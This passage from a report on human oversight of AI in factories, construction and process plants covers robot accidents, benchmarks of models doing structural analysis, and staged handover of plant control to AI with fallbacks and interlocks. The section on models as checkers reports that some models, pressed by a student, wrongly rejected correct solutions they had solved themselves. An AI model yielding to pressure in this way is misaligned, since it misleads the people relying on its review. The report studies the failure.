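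Police rejected this version a day later. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station says that the machine was not an AI robot and only moved boxes onto pallets. A second official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man near the robot holding a box, which probably triggered it. The sensor seems to have detected a real box, so the machine should be classed as fixed-logic automation.

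Isolation was again the verification step that failed. If the inspection needed power, the robot should have been in manual mode at reduced speed. The reports don't give its mode, but it evidently had enough power to grab him. They also mention no device for detecting people, and even a working box sensor can't confirm that a space is empty.

Kim's Associated Press report, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine. That finding is provisional, because police were still examining possible defects and safety problems. Human error would also not fully explain the death, because a machine that starts whenever a box appears leaves an inspector very little room for a mistake.

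Such cases don't show that Korean robots are unusually dangerous. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019, but the country also had the world's highest density of industrial robots in 2021, at 1,000 for every 10,000 employees.

### When a model chooses the motion

A learned policy is a model that computes each movement from camera images and other readings, instead of replaying a program. The robot may take a different path for every part, so an engineer can't rely on a path tested in advance. OSHA's manual says only that AI lets robot systems change their programming in response to sensor readings, and that this can create hazards employers need to address.

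A robot can pass a large number of test movements and still pose a substantial risk. If it makes 1,000 varied test movements and none is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe movements could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that makes 5,000 movements a day could make 15 unsafe ones daily. Showing that it makes fewer than one unsafe movement in a year of 250 working days would take 3.75 million test movements with none unsafe, equal to three years of normal work. The result would apply only to parts and lighting like those in the test.

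The human check therefore has to move from the path to the limits around it. OSHA distinguishes three spaces:

- **Maximum space** is everything the robot can reach.
- **Restricted space** is the part that stops or safety functions confine it to.
- **Operating space** is the part that it actually uses while running its program.

People working near a robot that runs a fixed program may come to rely on it staying within its operating space and treat the rest of the restricted space as safe. But a learned policy may move the arm anywhere in the restricted space, so the fence has to enclose all of it. An engineer can test the boundary of that space by commanding the arm to cross it and confirming that a separate safety function stops the robot. The test remains valid when the policy changes, as long as the policy can't alter the safety function.

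Lockout and the check that the space is empty work the same way whether a robot runs a fixed program or a learned policy, because it can't move without energy. Restarting is less predictable with a learned policy, which may produce a new movement if somebody shifted a part during the repair, while a fixed program usually continues from a known point.

Robots that work without a fence are a harder case. OSHA recommends identifying where such a robot might touch a person, then measuring the force and pressure of each contact before factory acceptance. A learned policy could cause a contact that was never assessed, for example by swinging the gripper at head height while a worker bends down. The danger also depends on what the gripper is holding. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German tests of a lightweight robot, some of them with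 screwdrivers, knives and needles. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. A site might therefore let a learned policy control the robot's movements but not its choice of tool.

AI can also help to detect people. Suresh and colleagues describe research that uses computer vision to keep robots out of zones around workers. But a detector trained mainly on images of standing workers could miss someone kneeling behind a conveyor. Such detection is useful alongside a gate interlock, but it is a poor substitute for one and does not replace lockout.

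### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition is its first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its safeguards and risk assessment.

According to OEM Magazine (2025), the main changes are that the standard now states its functional safety requirements explicitly, adds cybersecurity requirements, and introduces new classes of robot with matching test methods. It also absorbs ISO/TS 15066, a separate document on robots that share a space with people. Explicit requirements are easier to check. The old edition, for example, never stated a safety factor for lifting (Machine Design, *Warning! Explicit Content*, 2025).

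These changes affect learned control mainly through the limits. A dependable speed limit works the same way whether the motion command comes from a program or a model. Cybersecurity matters because an intruder who can change the limits can remove the protection that remains when nobody has tested the robot's path.

The standard leaves each site to decide when a change requires a new assessment. The Texas Department of Insurance recommends assessing risks before and after installing or updating any robotic system. As with a control-room assistant, each new version of a learned policy should count as an update. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed the settings. A checksum of the model file would also reveal a new version, but not how it behaves.

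### Accepted and rejected parts

AI visual inspection also leads to physical action, since its result can send a part to the next machine or to a scrap bin. A person can easily recheck a rejected part if it waits in a tray, but an accepted part is harder to recheck because it moves on with the others and may soon be inside a finished product.

Suppose a camera inspects 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective. It rejects 95 of the defective parts and 198 (2%) of the good ones. An inspector who reviews the rejected parts finds that two-thirds of them are good, and may start to release parts too readily. The other five defective parts are among the 9,707 the camera accepted. If the inspector also checks 100 accepted parts at random each day, they will find a defective one about every 20 days.

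Holding the parts that the model classified with the least confidence would probably be more useful, although this misses defective parts that it passes with high confidence. Workers at the next station may notice those defects, as Ford's experienced engineers noticed defects that the company's cameras had missed. These workers need the authority to set a part aside and hold the rest of the batch without first proving the camera wrong. The factory also has to record which batch each part belongs to, or nobody will know which other parts to hold.

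## Signing off designs and site plans in construction

In construction, an AI output may take weeks to become physical because it is first a calculation, drawing, lifting plan or work sequence, whereas a defective part that a factory camera misses may be inside a finished product the same day. The crew working from a drawing usually can't tell whether AI helped produce it, and a wrong dimension looks as official as the rest of the drawing.

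### One beam, from brief to concrete

Suppose an engineer uses an AI assistant to design a concrete floor beam. The beam spans 8 metres and is simply supported, meaning each end rests on a support that lets it rotate. It carries 20 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), or about two tonnes per metre, including its own weight and the usual safety factors.

The engineer first checks the inputs against the architect's current drawings and the planned use of the floor. If the floor must carry 5 kN per square metre and the beam supports a strip 4 metres wide, the load is 5 × 4 = 20 kN/m. Software can reject inputs that have a missing support or a load in the wrong unit.

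The assistant then calculates the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam. A second engineer calculates it independently by hand. For this beam, the largest moment is in the middle:

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kNm

where w is the load per metre and L the span. If the assistant's output is 16 kNm, it contains a tenfold error, perhaps from a misplaced decimal point. The error matters because the moment determines how much steel goes into the beam. With typical values for the steel and the beam's depth, 160 kNm requires 817 square millimetres of steel, or three bars 20 mm thick. For 16 kNm, a single 12 mm bar would appear to be enough.

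The hand check is less useful when the checker starts from the same wrong information as the assistant.

| Error | Assistant's moment | Hand check | Correct moment | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced decimal point | 16 kNm | 160 kNm | 160 kNm | Yes |
| The assistant assumes that the ends can't rotate | 53 kNm | 160 kNm | 160 kNm | Yes |
| The assistant and the checker both assume this | 53 kNm | 53 kNm | 160 kNm | No |
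| Both use 20 kN/m, but the load is 25 kN/m | 160 kNm | 160 kNm | 200 kNm | No |
| Both use 8 m, but the architect has moved a column and the span is now 9 m | 160 kNm | 160 kNm | 203 kNm | No |

The checker should therefore take the load, span and supports from the original drawings, not from the assistant's summary. The formula also covers only bending in the middle of the beam, so shear near the supports, sagging and the connections need their own checks. At five minutes per beam, checking a building with 300 beams would take 25 hours, so the checker might choose one beam of each type and all the heavily loaded ones.

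Next, the responsible engineer reviews the design as a whole, checking, for instance, whether the columns below can carry the beam and whether the bars fit where beams cross, and then signs the drawing. The signature makes a named person answerable for the design, but its reliability as a safeguard depends on the quality of the review.

On site, the beam reaches a hold point, a stage at which work stops until a named person has inspected it and released the next step. The crew doesn't pour concrete until an inspector has counted the reinforcing bars and measured their thickness and position. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement in which a crew, rather than a machine, waits for approval. The inspection takes place at the last point when a missing bar is easy to find, because once concrete covers the bars, finding a missing one means scanning the beam or breaking it open.

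However, the inspector checks that the bars match the drawing, without checking whether the design can carry the loads. If the true load is 25 kN/m, the beam needs 1,022 square millimetres of steel, which takes four bars. The inspector still releases the pour after finding the three bars that the drawing specifies.

### Sleipner A

An analysis error sank the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform in a Norwegian fjord on 23 August 1991. The analysis used conventional engineering software, not AI. The base had 24 cells, each 12 metres across. Where three cells met, their walls enclosed a triangular space called a tricell, which was open at the top and filled with water as the base went deeper. A tricell wall failed during a controlled lowering to prepare for fitting the deck.

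The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each approximately. Their model of the tricell underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, according to the research organization SINTEF, so the true stresses were nearly 1.9 times the calculated ones. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it happened.

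Ivar (1997), in a paper for SINTEF, identifies the arrangement of the steel bars as a second error. The wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that help concrete resist shear, and Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* attributes their absence to the same faulty analysis. Continuing the stirrups higher up the wall, or making some other bars half a metre longer, would have let the tricell withstand about 20 metres more water. According to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder, Norwegian Contractors, later confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections.

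A hand check could have exposed an error of this size. At a depth of 65 metres, water presses on a wall with about 650 kN per square metre. On an example strip of wall 1 metre high that spans 4 metres, the water pushes with 650 × 4 = 2,600 kN, so each end has to carry 1,300 kN. If a program's result is 53% of that, about 690 kN, it leaves out nearly half of the water's force. The engineering simulation association NAFEMS later based an exercise on the platform, and its *NBC Number 06* (2016) includes hand calculations among the ways to check such results.

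Running the same model again would have given the same wrong answer. Ivar's lessons include better teaching of basic structural mechanics and automatic warnings in commercial software when a result may be unreliable. Both also make sense for AI-assisted design, where an engineer may receive a complete analysis without having built the model behind it.

### Tests on structural analysis

Recent tests give some idea of how often language models make such errors. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3, by now an old model, for the forces at the supports of simple beams, and ran each version of each problem 500 times. For a simply supported beam, 87% of the answers were right on average with one point load and about 75% with two. When a beam extended past its support and carried a combination of loads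 on the overhang, fewer than 10% were right in the worst case.

Liu and colleagues describe three typical errors. In one, the load was directly above one support, but the model divided it equally between both. In another, the model set up the right equations but made a mistake in the algebra. In the third, it calculated the right force but reported it as pointing down instead of up. A quick check that the upward forces equal the load would catch the third error but not the first. If the load is 10 kN, two support forces of 5 kN still add up to 10 kN, so the checker has to compare the turning effects to find the error.

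Accuracy rose above 99% when the model wrote code for an established analysis program and the program did the calculation. The main risk then is code that describes the wrong structure. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, using 20 building frames, each ten times in three programs. In the open-source program OpenSees, 51% of GPT-5.2's scripts ran but only 18% gave the right forces, so about two-thirds of the scripts that ran gave the wrong forces. For a frame with sections three, two and four storeys high, one script placed a beam straight across from the first column to the last, even though the section in between was lower.

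Gemini 3 Pro did much better, with 79% correct, and every script that ran was right. In the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS, neither model got any problems right, mostly because the programs couldn't import the files. A script that runs and returns plausible forces for the wrong frame is more dangerous than a failed import, which wastes time but is unlikely to mislead anyone.

Geng and colleagues also built a system of specialized agents, which averaged 98% to 100% in the three programs. It handles only rectangular frames described in a fixed format. They point out that engineers routinely compare results from several programs, which their system makes easy. But the system generates all three scripts from one description of the frame, so a mistake in that description would appear in all three results.

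*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on the full design process, from a written request to a finished analysis and report. With only general-purpose guidance, they produced some structural model in 87% of attempts but got everything right in only 22%. Guidance for each type of structure and stricter validation raised the fully correct share to 83%. All three attempts at the same task succeeded in only 67% of cases. The success rate was 53% when the AI models started from an image or a drawing file.

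By contrast, *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) finds that leading AI models perform near expert level on questions from nine engineering fields, while much smaller models do far worse. The two findings are compatible because answering a question well is easier than keeping a chain of engineering models, loads and results consistent. An engineer who has seen an AI model answer textbook questions correctly may therefore expect too much of it on a project.

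### Drawings and building codes

Engineers often adapt an existing drawing to new dimensions, and current models are poor at this. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on drawings from real bridge and tunnel projects. The best, GPT-6 Astra, answered 93% to 95% of questions about the drawings correctly. When it had to produce a new sheet from an old one and a changed dimension, it got only 48% of the changed values right, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 49%. Both would have scored higher overall by submitting the old sheet unchanged.

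In one task, a steel bar in a bridge support was lengthened from 3,430 to 5,042 mm, and other bars had to change with it. GPT-6 Astra got three types of bar right. For a fourth it calculated 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm, and it left a fifth unchanged, which made every total wrong. A reviewer who compares the old and new sheets will naturally look at the values that changed, so they are most likely to miss the fifth bar. Listing beforehand which values should change would help.

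Another kind of error may not show on a printed drawing. Drawing files sort lines into layers, such as one for outlines and one for reinforcement, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 60% on a measure that required lines to be on the right layer. A file with reinforcing bars on the outline layer can print exactly like a correct one, but an engineer who later selects the reinforcement layer to change all the bars would miss any on the outline layer. The reviewer needs to open the file as well as read the print. Zheng and colleagues compare each sheet with the designers' file and don't test whether the structure is strong enough.

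Another difficulty is that building codes differ from place to place. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. Proprietary models scored about 80% to 90% on multiple-choice questions. The best of them, Grok-4, dropped from 90% to 84% when the question didn't mention Hong Kong. An engineer should therefore always name the jurisdiction when asking a model, and then look up the clause.

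Local architects and fire engineers also rated free-text answers from five of the model versions, whose average accuracy scores ranged from about 57 to 65 out of 100. On this scale, an answer that leaves out critical information gets 60 and one with invented content gets 30. The models were not the newest, and a length limit may have lowered their scores. The experts disagreed so strongly about 32 of the 100 questions that Qiu and colleagues left those questions out, so human reviewers are an imperfect standard too, at least where the code is open to interpretation.

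### A language model as the checker

If models can solve these problems, an engineer might ask one to check another engineer's work or their own. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 trusses, which are frames of straight bars joined in triangles. The models solved between 64.5% and 97% of the problems. They were better at finding errors that the researchers had planted in students' solutions, naming the faulty step in at least 90% of cases.

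The conditions were easy, so this result may be less promising for design review than it sounds. The solutions were neatly typed, and each contained at most one error, nearly always in the first or second step. A real calculation may contain several errors and skip steps.

The models did worse when a student insisted that correct work was wrong and asked where the mistake was. Some then rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did this in 1.6% of these cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test how often the models reject correct work when the question is neutral, so the pressure may not explain all of these failures. Still, an engineer who wants a second opinion would do better to ask "Is this correct?" than "What's wrong with this?", and should also keep the independent hand calculation.

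### What engineering bodies advise

US engineering bodies agree that the engineer stays responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) adopted a policy in July 2024 stating that AI can't replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer. The policy covers planning, design, construction, operation and maintenance, so an engineer can't blame the software for a faulty beam or inspection plan.

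The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), a trade body for engineering firms, offers more practical but softer advice. ACEC's *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* are suggestions, and ACEC stresses that they don't set a standard of care, the level of skill against which a court might judge an engineer. In August 2026, ACEC's research arm published a report on the risks AI brings to engineering firms. According to HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026), one of the report's main points is that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work whether or not they use AI. In the report itself, ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the author follows this principle by disclosing the use of AI for analysis and drafting and taking responsibility for the conclusions.

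*Generative Artificial Intelligence Program*, from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), describes a sample AI policy that NCSEA's foundation has published for structural engineering firms to adapt.

Someone responsible for a design has a reason to check it, but may lack the time or skill. If a firm uses AI to produce three times as many drawings with the same number of senior engineers, each engineer has a third of the time per drawing, and the signature doesn't show the difference. Firms could limit rushed reviews by setting a minimum review time for each type of document and recording which calculations the reviewer repeated.

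### The Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed onto the road below, although a second firm had reviewed the design. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten others were injured. The case did not involve AI. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on a joint in the main span and the joint's strength. Construction Dive reports that the load was almost double FIGG's figure and that the joint was weaker than FIGG had calculated.

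The independent reviewer, Louis Berger, missed these errors. It didn't have the budget to evaluate the joints. It also didn't analyse the construction stages, which it said would have cost more and taken longer, according to Equipment World.

The reviewer was also poorly placed to object. According to the NTSB's account of the contracts, FIGG itself had hired Louis Berger, so the reviewer was checking its own client's work. Florida's transport department had not prequalified Louis Berger for this kind of review, and the department's oversight didn't catch that either. A client who wants an independent check should hire the reviewer directly and specify in the contract which parts and construction stages the review must cover.

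The deaths could still have been prevented when large cracks appeared at the joint before the collapse. A photograph taken two days before the collapse shows one of them. FIGG's engineer of record, who was formally responsible for the design, didn't recognize what the cracks meant and didn't get an independent review of the repair plan. The road stayed open. AASHTO Journal quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who blamed the failure of "all concerned parties" to act on the visible damage.

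A hold point with a fixed trigger might have worked better than judgement here. For example, the contract could have required the crew to stop work and close the road once a crack exceeded a stated width, and to wait until an engineer from outside the project had inspected it. The people on site would then not have had to persuade the designer that something was wrong. The same trigger would be useful for an AI-assisted design, because a crack is evidence about the real structure that doesn't depend on anyone's model of it.

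### Lifting plans and build orders

The stages that Louis Berger left out matter for AI as well, since a structure can be safe when finished but unsafe halfway through. *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?* (2026) has models work out the build order of a timber frame from five pictures and label each step "safe" or "critical". Its software rejects a plan if the size of the building plot doesn't match the given figures, but this check doesn't test whether the half-built walls will stand up in the wind. Somebody with site experience has to go through the order and check what holds each piece up until the next one is in place.

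Lifting plans need a check on the day of the lift. Suppose an AI-assisted plan has a crane lift a 2.5-tonne beam from 10 metres away, where the crane can safely lift 4 tonnes. The crew finds a new trench where the crane should stand, so they set the crane up 16 metres from the beam, where its limit is 2.2 tonnes. The plan was correct when the engineer signed it, but the lift would now overload the crane. Before the lift, the supervisor should measure the distance, confirm the beam's weight including slings and hook, and inspect the ground under the crane. If any of these differs from the plan, the crew should wait for a new plan.

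### Machines that dig and build

Autonomous excavators and bulldozers shape the ground to match a digital design model, and construction robots use similar models to drill holes or lay bricks. Site operators clear people from the work area and allow for stopping distance much as mine operators do with driverless trucks. The additional problem on a building site is that the design model may not match the ground.

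| The model assumes | What may be different | Check on site |
|---|---|---|
| A correct height reference | Someone has knocked a survey marker | Measure a known point before each shift |
| No pipes or cables in the way | An old gas pipe is missing from the records | Scan the ground, then dig by hand to expose anything found |
| Firm soil | Rain has softened it, or there is an old cellar | Inspect and test the soil before heavy machines drive on it |
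| Walls and floors as drawn | A crew built a column 40 mm out of place | Measure the finished work before a robot drills into it |

Small errors add up quickly when a machine repeats them. If the height reference is wrong by 100 mm, an excavator levelling a site of 50 by 40 metres will dig out 200 cubic metres too much. The machine's display would still show the ground at the planned height, because it uses the same wrong reference. A surveyor with a separate instrument would find the error after the first few metres.

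It makes sense to put one hold point after a small trial area and another before the machine digs close to a known pipe. When the ground differs from the model, the site crew can stop the machine, but they shouldn't simply change the model to match. Softer soil may require deeper foundations, and that decision belongs to the engineer who signed the design.

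## Running without approval of each action

Ordinary controllers have moved valves for decades without anyone approving each move. Engineers trust them partly because their rules are short enough to analyse, like the one-line formula for the simulated reactor's heating. A learned model is harder to analyse, so a site that wants to run one in closed-loop mode needs evidence of how it behaves. The site can collect that evidence by gradually giving the model more authority.

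### From recording to control

The table shows how this might work for the simulated reactor, which normally runs at 335.74 K and accepts setpoints from 325 to 340 K. The criteria and the narrower temperature ranges are illustrative.

| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence for moving on | What should reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Logs a setpoint that operators don't see | No dangerous setpoint in replays of past faults or in months of live data | A new model version, which restarts the record |
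| Comparison | Logs a setpoint next to the operator's choice | Engineers find its choice at least as good in nearly every large disagreement | An error that nobody can explain |
| Supervised trial | Prepares a setpoint for an operator to approve | The plant responds as forecast, and operators have practised taking over | Repeated rejections for the same reason |
| Narrow closed loop | Sets 335 to 337 K without approval | No breach in any season or with any product, and every handover to the fallback worked | A breach, a failed sensor or a failed handover |
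| Wider closed loop | Sets 332 to 338 K without approval | No further step | Any of these, or a change to the plant |

Testing comes before the first stage. CISA recommends testing the AI first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then connecting it to the production plant.

Recording the AI's choices without acting on them can't harm the plant, but the log leaves out what those choices would have caused. Suppose the AI would have set the temperature to 338 K at noon, but the operator kept it at 336 K. Five minutes later, the AI receives readings from a plant at 336 K, so the log doesn't show what the AI would have done next at 338 K. An error that grows with each step could go unnoticed until a simulation or a live trial.

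The comparison is most useful where the AI and the operators disagree. Suppose their choices differ by more than 1 K in 60 of 1,000 cases, and engineers who don't know which choice was the AI's judge the AI's to be worse in six of the 60. The site can learn more from what those six cases have in common than from the 0.6% error rate. If all six came during a change of feed, the site can leave feed changes to the operators and carry on with the rest. The 940 cases of agreement are weaker evidence than they seem, because the operator and the AI may have relied on the same faulty gauge.

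The variety of conditions in a trial matters more than the number of decisions. An AI that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days, but it makes most of them in similar weather and with the same equipment. Even a full year without a serious error shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such errors is below about three a year. No trial is long enough to show that an accident will happen less than once in a thousand years, so protections that don't depend on the AI have to cover that risk.

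A plant should withdraw an AI's authority more quickly than it extends it. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* argues that authority should shrink automatically when data quality, production conditions or the model's behaviour change. It also argues that good performance at one task doesn't justify more authority in another. How much authority to withdraw depends on the reason. After a sensor fails, the AI may resume once somebody has repaired and tested the sensor. After an unexplained bad decision, it should return to the comparison stage, because nobody can predict when the next one will come.

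### Google, Yokogawa and Borouge

Three companies have described moving to operation without approval of each action. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) covers Google's data centres, Yokogawa (2023) covers a distillation column in Japan, and Honeywell (2026) covers Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. All results in the table are the companies' own figures.

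| | Google | Yokogawa | Honeywell and Borouge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Nine months of results by mid-2018 | 35 days in early 2022, then most of a year, then routine use | Not stated; trials took place in 2025 |
| Controlled variables | Settings of cooling equipment | Two valves | Not stated |
| Limits | Operators' constraints and a deliberately narrow range | Liquid level within 5% of its target | Not stated |
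| Fallback | Rules in the local control system | The plant's normal control system | Not stated |
| Results | Improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% | 40% less steam than under manual control | "Potential" efficiency gain of up to 20% |

In 2016, Google began using AI to recommend how to cool its data centres. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within operating limits. DeepMind reported that, in tests at a live data centre, cooling used 40% less energy with the recommendations switched on than with them off.

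Gamble and Gao report that operators told Google the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without manual work. The direct-control system acted every five minutes, so a person approving each round of actions would have had 288 requests a day. Software discarded actions in which the AI had low confidence and checked the rest against the operators' constraints. The local control system then checked the instructions again before carrying them out.

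The saving of about 30% is lower than the 40% from the advisory stage, possibly because Google had restricted the range in which the AI could act. The two figures use different measures, so they can't be used to work out how much the restriction reduced the saving. A bad cooling setting may waste power or overheat some servers, which is less dangerous than the release of flammable material that can happen at a distillation column.

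The Japanese column, at Yokkaichi, separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers couldn't handle disturbances from changes in the weather, so operators set two valves by hand. Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The model learned on a simulator in about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article by a Yokogawa vice president.

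The next tests used past data, including periods with problems, and then live data (Yokogawa, 2022). The companies also checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with the model's choices. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators typed the model's valve settings into the control system themselves before the model took over the valves. The project counted as a success only if the column ran for at least 30 days under AI control before a scheduled shutdown. Fixing that criterion in advance was good practice because it prevented the companies from stopping after a good week and declaring success.

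The 40% saving in steam is less certain than the long running time. The figure comes from comparing the AI with earlier manual control, so differences in weather or feed could explain part of the saving. Switching the AI on and off, as Google did, gives better evidence of whether the AI caused a saving.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the same model was used throughout. In one, Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. In its customer account, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the customer account is right, the 35 days and the following year are evidence about two different versions.

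Borouge has published much less. In *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), it announced that a proof of concept on a live plant had ended, and reported that downtime could fall by 20% and operating costs by up to 15%. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026), an article for Honeywell, Russ Ford writes that an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. He calls the pilot a step toward closed-loop operation.

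A short pilot can't establish a 20% cut in downtime. If a plant stops unexpectedly four times a year on average, it has about a 72% chance of running for a month without an unexpected stop, even without AI. The announcements are reasonable evidence that a large producer let an AI agent act on a live plant, but they contain little evidence of how well it worked.

### Returning to a simpler controller

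The first protection in closed-loop mode is a simpler controller that takes over when the AI fails or goes outside its limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms at Google, several of which concern this handover. Software monitored the constraints continuously and switched to a neutral state after a violation. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control then passed smoothly to the local rules.

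For a smooth handover, the ordinary controller's accumulated term *I* must be set so that its first signal matches the AI's last one. Suppose the AI has set the reactor's heating signal to 0.75 when it fails, with the temperature at its setpoint. The ordinary controller's signal is then its normal value of 0.61 plus *I*. If *I* starts at zero, the signal drops at once from 0.75 to 0.61 and disturbs the process. If *I* starts at 0.14, the signal stays at 0.75 and the controller adjusts it gradually. When the AI's setting is itself dangerous, a gradual change would prolong the danger, so the plant should go straight to a safe setting.

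The fallback also needs enough time to work, which limits how wide the AI's range can be:

latest handover temperature = interlock temperature − fastest rise × fallback response time

The reactor's interlock acts at 348 K. If the temperature can rise 1.5 K a minute and the fallback needs six minutes to stop the rise, the fallback has to take over by 348 − 1.5 × 6 = 339 K, which is 1 K above the highest setpoint in the table of stages. A site that wanted to let the AI set 340 K would first need a faster fallback, however good the AI's record was.

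The AI can also lose its connection to the plant, especially when it runs in a distant data centre. The equipment may then keep following the last command it received. If the AI sends commands every five minutes, a local timer could switch to the fallback after ten minutes without a new one. When the connection returns, the AI should wait until an operator confirms the plant's state, just as driverless trucks shouldn't restart merely because their network is back. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent access to the control network. A closed-loop system has to send commands back, so the site should restrict that route to a few named setpoints.

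One of the staff at the Yokkaichi plant told Yokogawa that they could stop the AI and return to normal control if something went wrong. This fallback is weaker than it sounds, because conventional control had never managed those two valves and operators would presumably have to set them by hand again. To stay in practice, they would need regular manual shifts, which would use some extra steam.

### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

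A fallback controller is meant to keep the process running, while an interlock or a safety instrumented system stops it or makes it safe. On the reactor, a safety instrumented system might consist of a second thermometer, a separate logic unit and a valve that cuts off the heating. According to Yokogawa, the Yokkaichi trial kept the plant's existing interlocks and other safety functions, and the companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

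These protections are useful only to the extent that they are independent of the AI. If the AI can change the interlock's limit from 348 to 355 K, one bad decision can both overheat the reactor and remove the protection. If the AI and the safety system share a thermometer, one false reading affects both. They can also share power supplies, networks and maintenance records without anyone noticing. Site staff can look for such links by asking, for each component, what would still work if it failed.

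Closed-loop AI may also trigger the protections more often. A model that saves energy by running hot will tend to settle near the upper limit, where a small disturbance can set off the interlock. Operators may have stayed a few degrees below that limit out of habit. Google's narrower range reduces this risk, and a site can monitor the risk by comparing how often the fallback and the interlock activate before and after the switch to closed-loop control.

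### The layers-of-protection calculation

Engineers estimate the combined effect of such protections with a layers-of-protection analysis. They start with the number of demands a year, meaning situations that would lead to an accident if nothing intervened, and multiply it by the chance that each protection fails. With illustrative values of 0.5 demands a year, 0.1 for operator failure and 0.01 for failure of the safety system,

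0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents a year

or one every 2,000 years. Without the operator, the result is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or one every 200 years.

Multiplying the protections' failure probabilities is valid only if the protections fail independently. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 10 K too low. The AI responds by raising the heating, the operator's screen shows a normal temperature, and an alarm that uses the same thermometer stays silent. The operator's chance of failure is then close to 1, so the site can't justify using 0.1 in its calculation.

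The table assumes that 30% of demands start with a false reading of this kind. The operator always misses those and misses 10% of the rest, which gives an overall failure rate of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

| Arrangement | Accidents a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and safety system both independent | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Operator relies on the AI's sensor | 0.00185 | 540 years |
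| No operator | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Operator and safety system both rely on the AI's sensor | 0.15 | 7 years |

In the last row, each false reading leads directly to an accident, and those accidents account for almost all of the total (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). A second thermometer for the safety system would therefore prevent far more accidents than a more attentive operator would.

Operators can still count in the calculation after they stop approving each action, because they can respond to an alarm from a separate sensor if there is enough time and the site has somebody trained and free to do it. Staffing decisions may undermine this. Honeywell promotes its system partly as a way to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run plants. Both could make operators more likely to fail in cases the AI can't handle.

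Better control could compensate by reducing demands. If a site no longer counts on the operator at all, the AI has to cut demands from 0.5 to 0.05 a year to bring the result back to 0.0005. A 20% cut, the same percentage as Borouge's potential reduction in downtime, would give 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, still eight times the original figure. Showing that the rate is as low as 0.05 would take about 60 years of operation without a demand, or one year without a demand at 60 similar plants.

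### Buncefield

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 shows how protections can fail together, although it involved fixed-logic automation rather than AI. According to the official UK investigation, a storage tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in from a pipeline overnight. The control room's screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. The high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they didn't sound.

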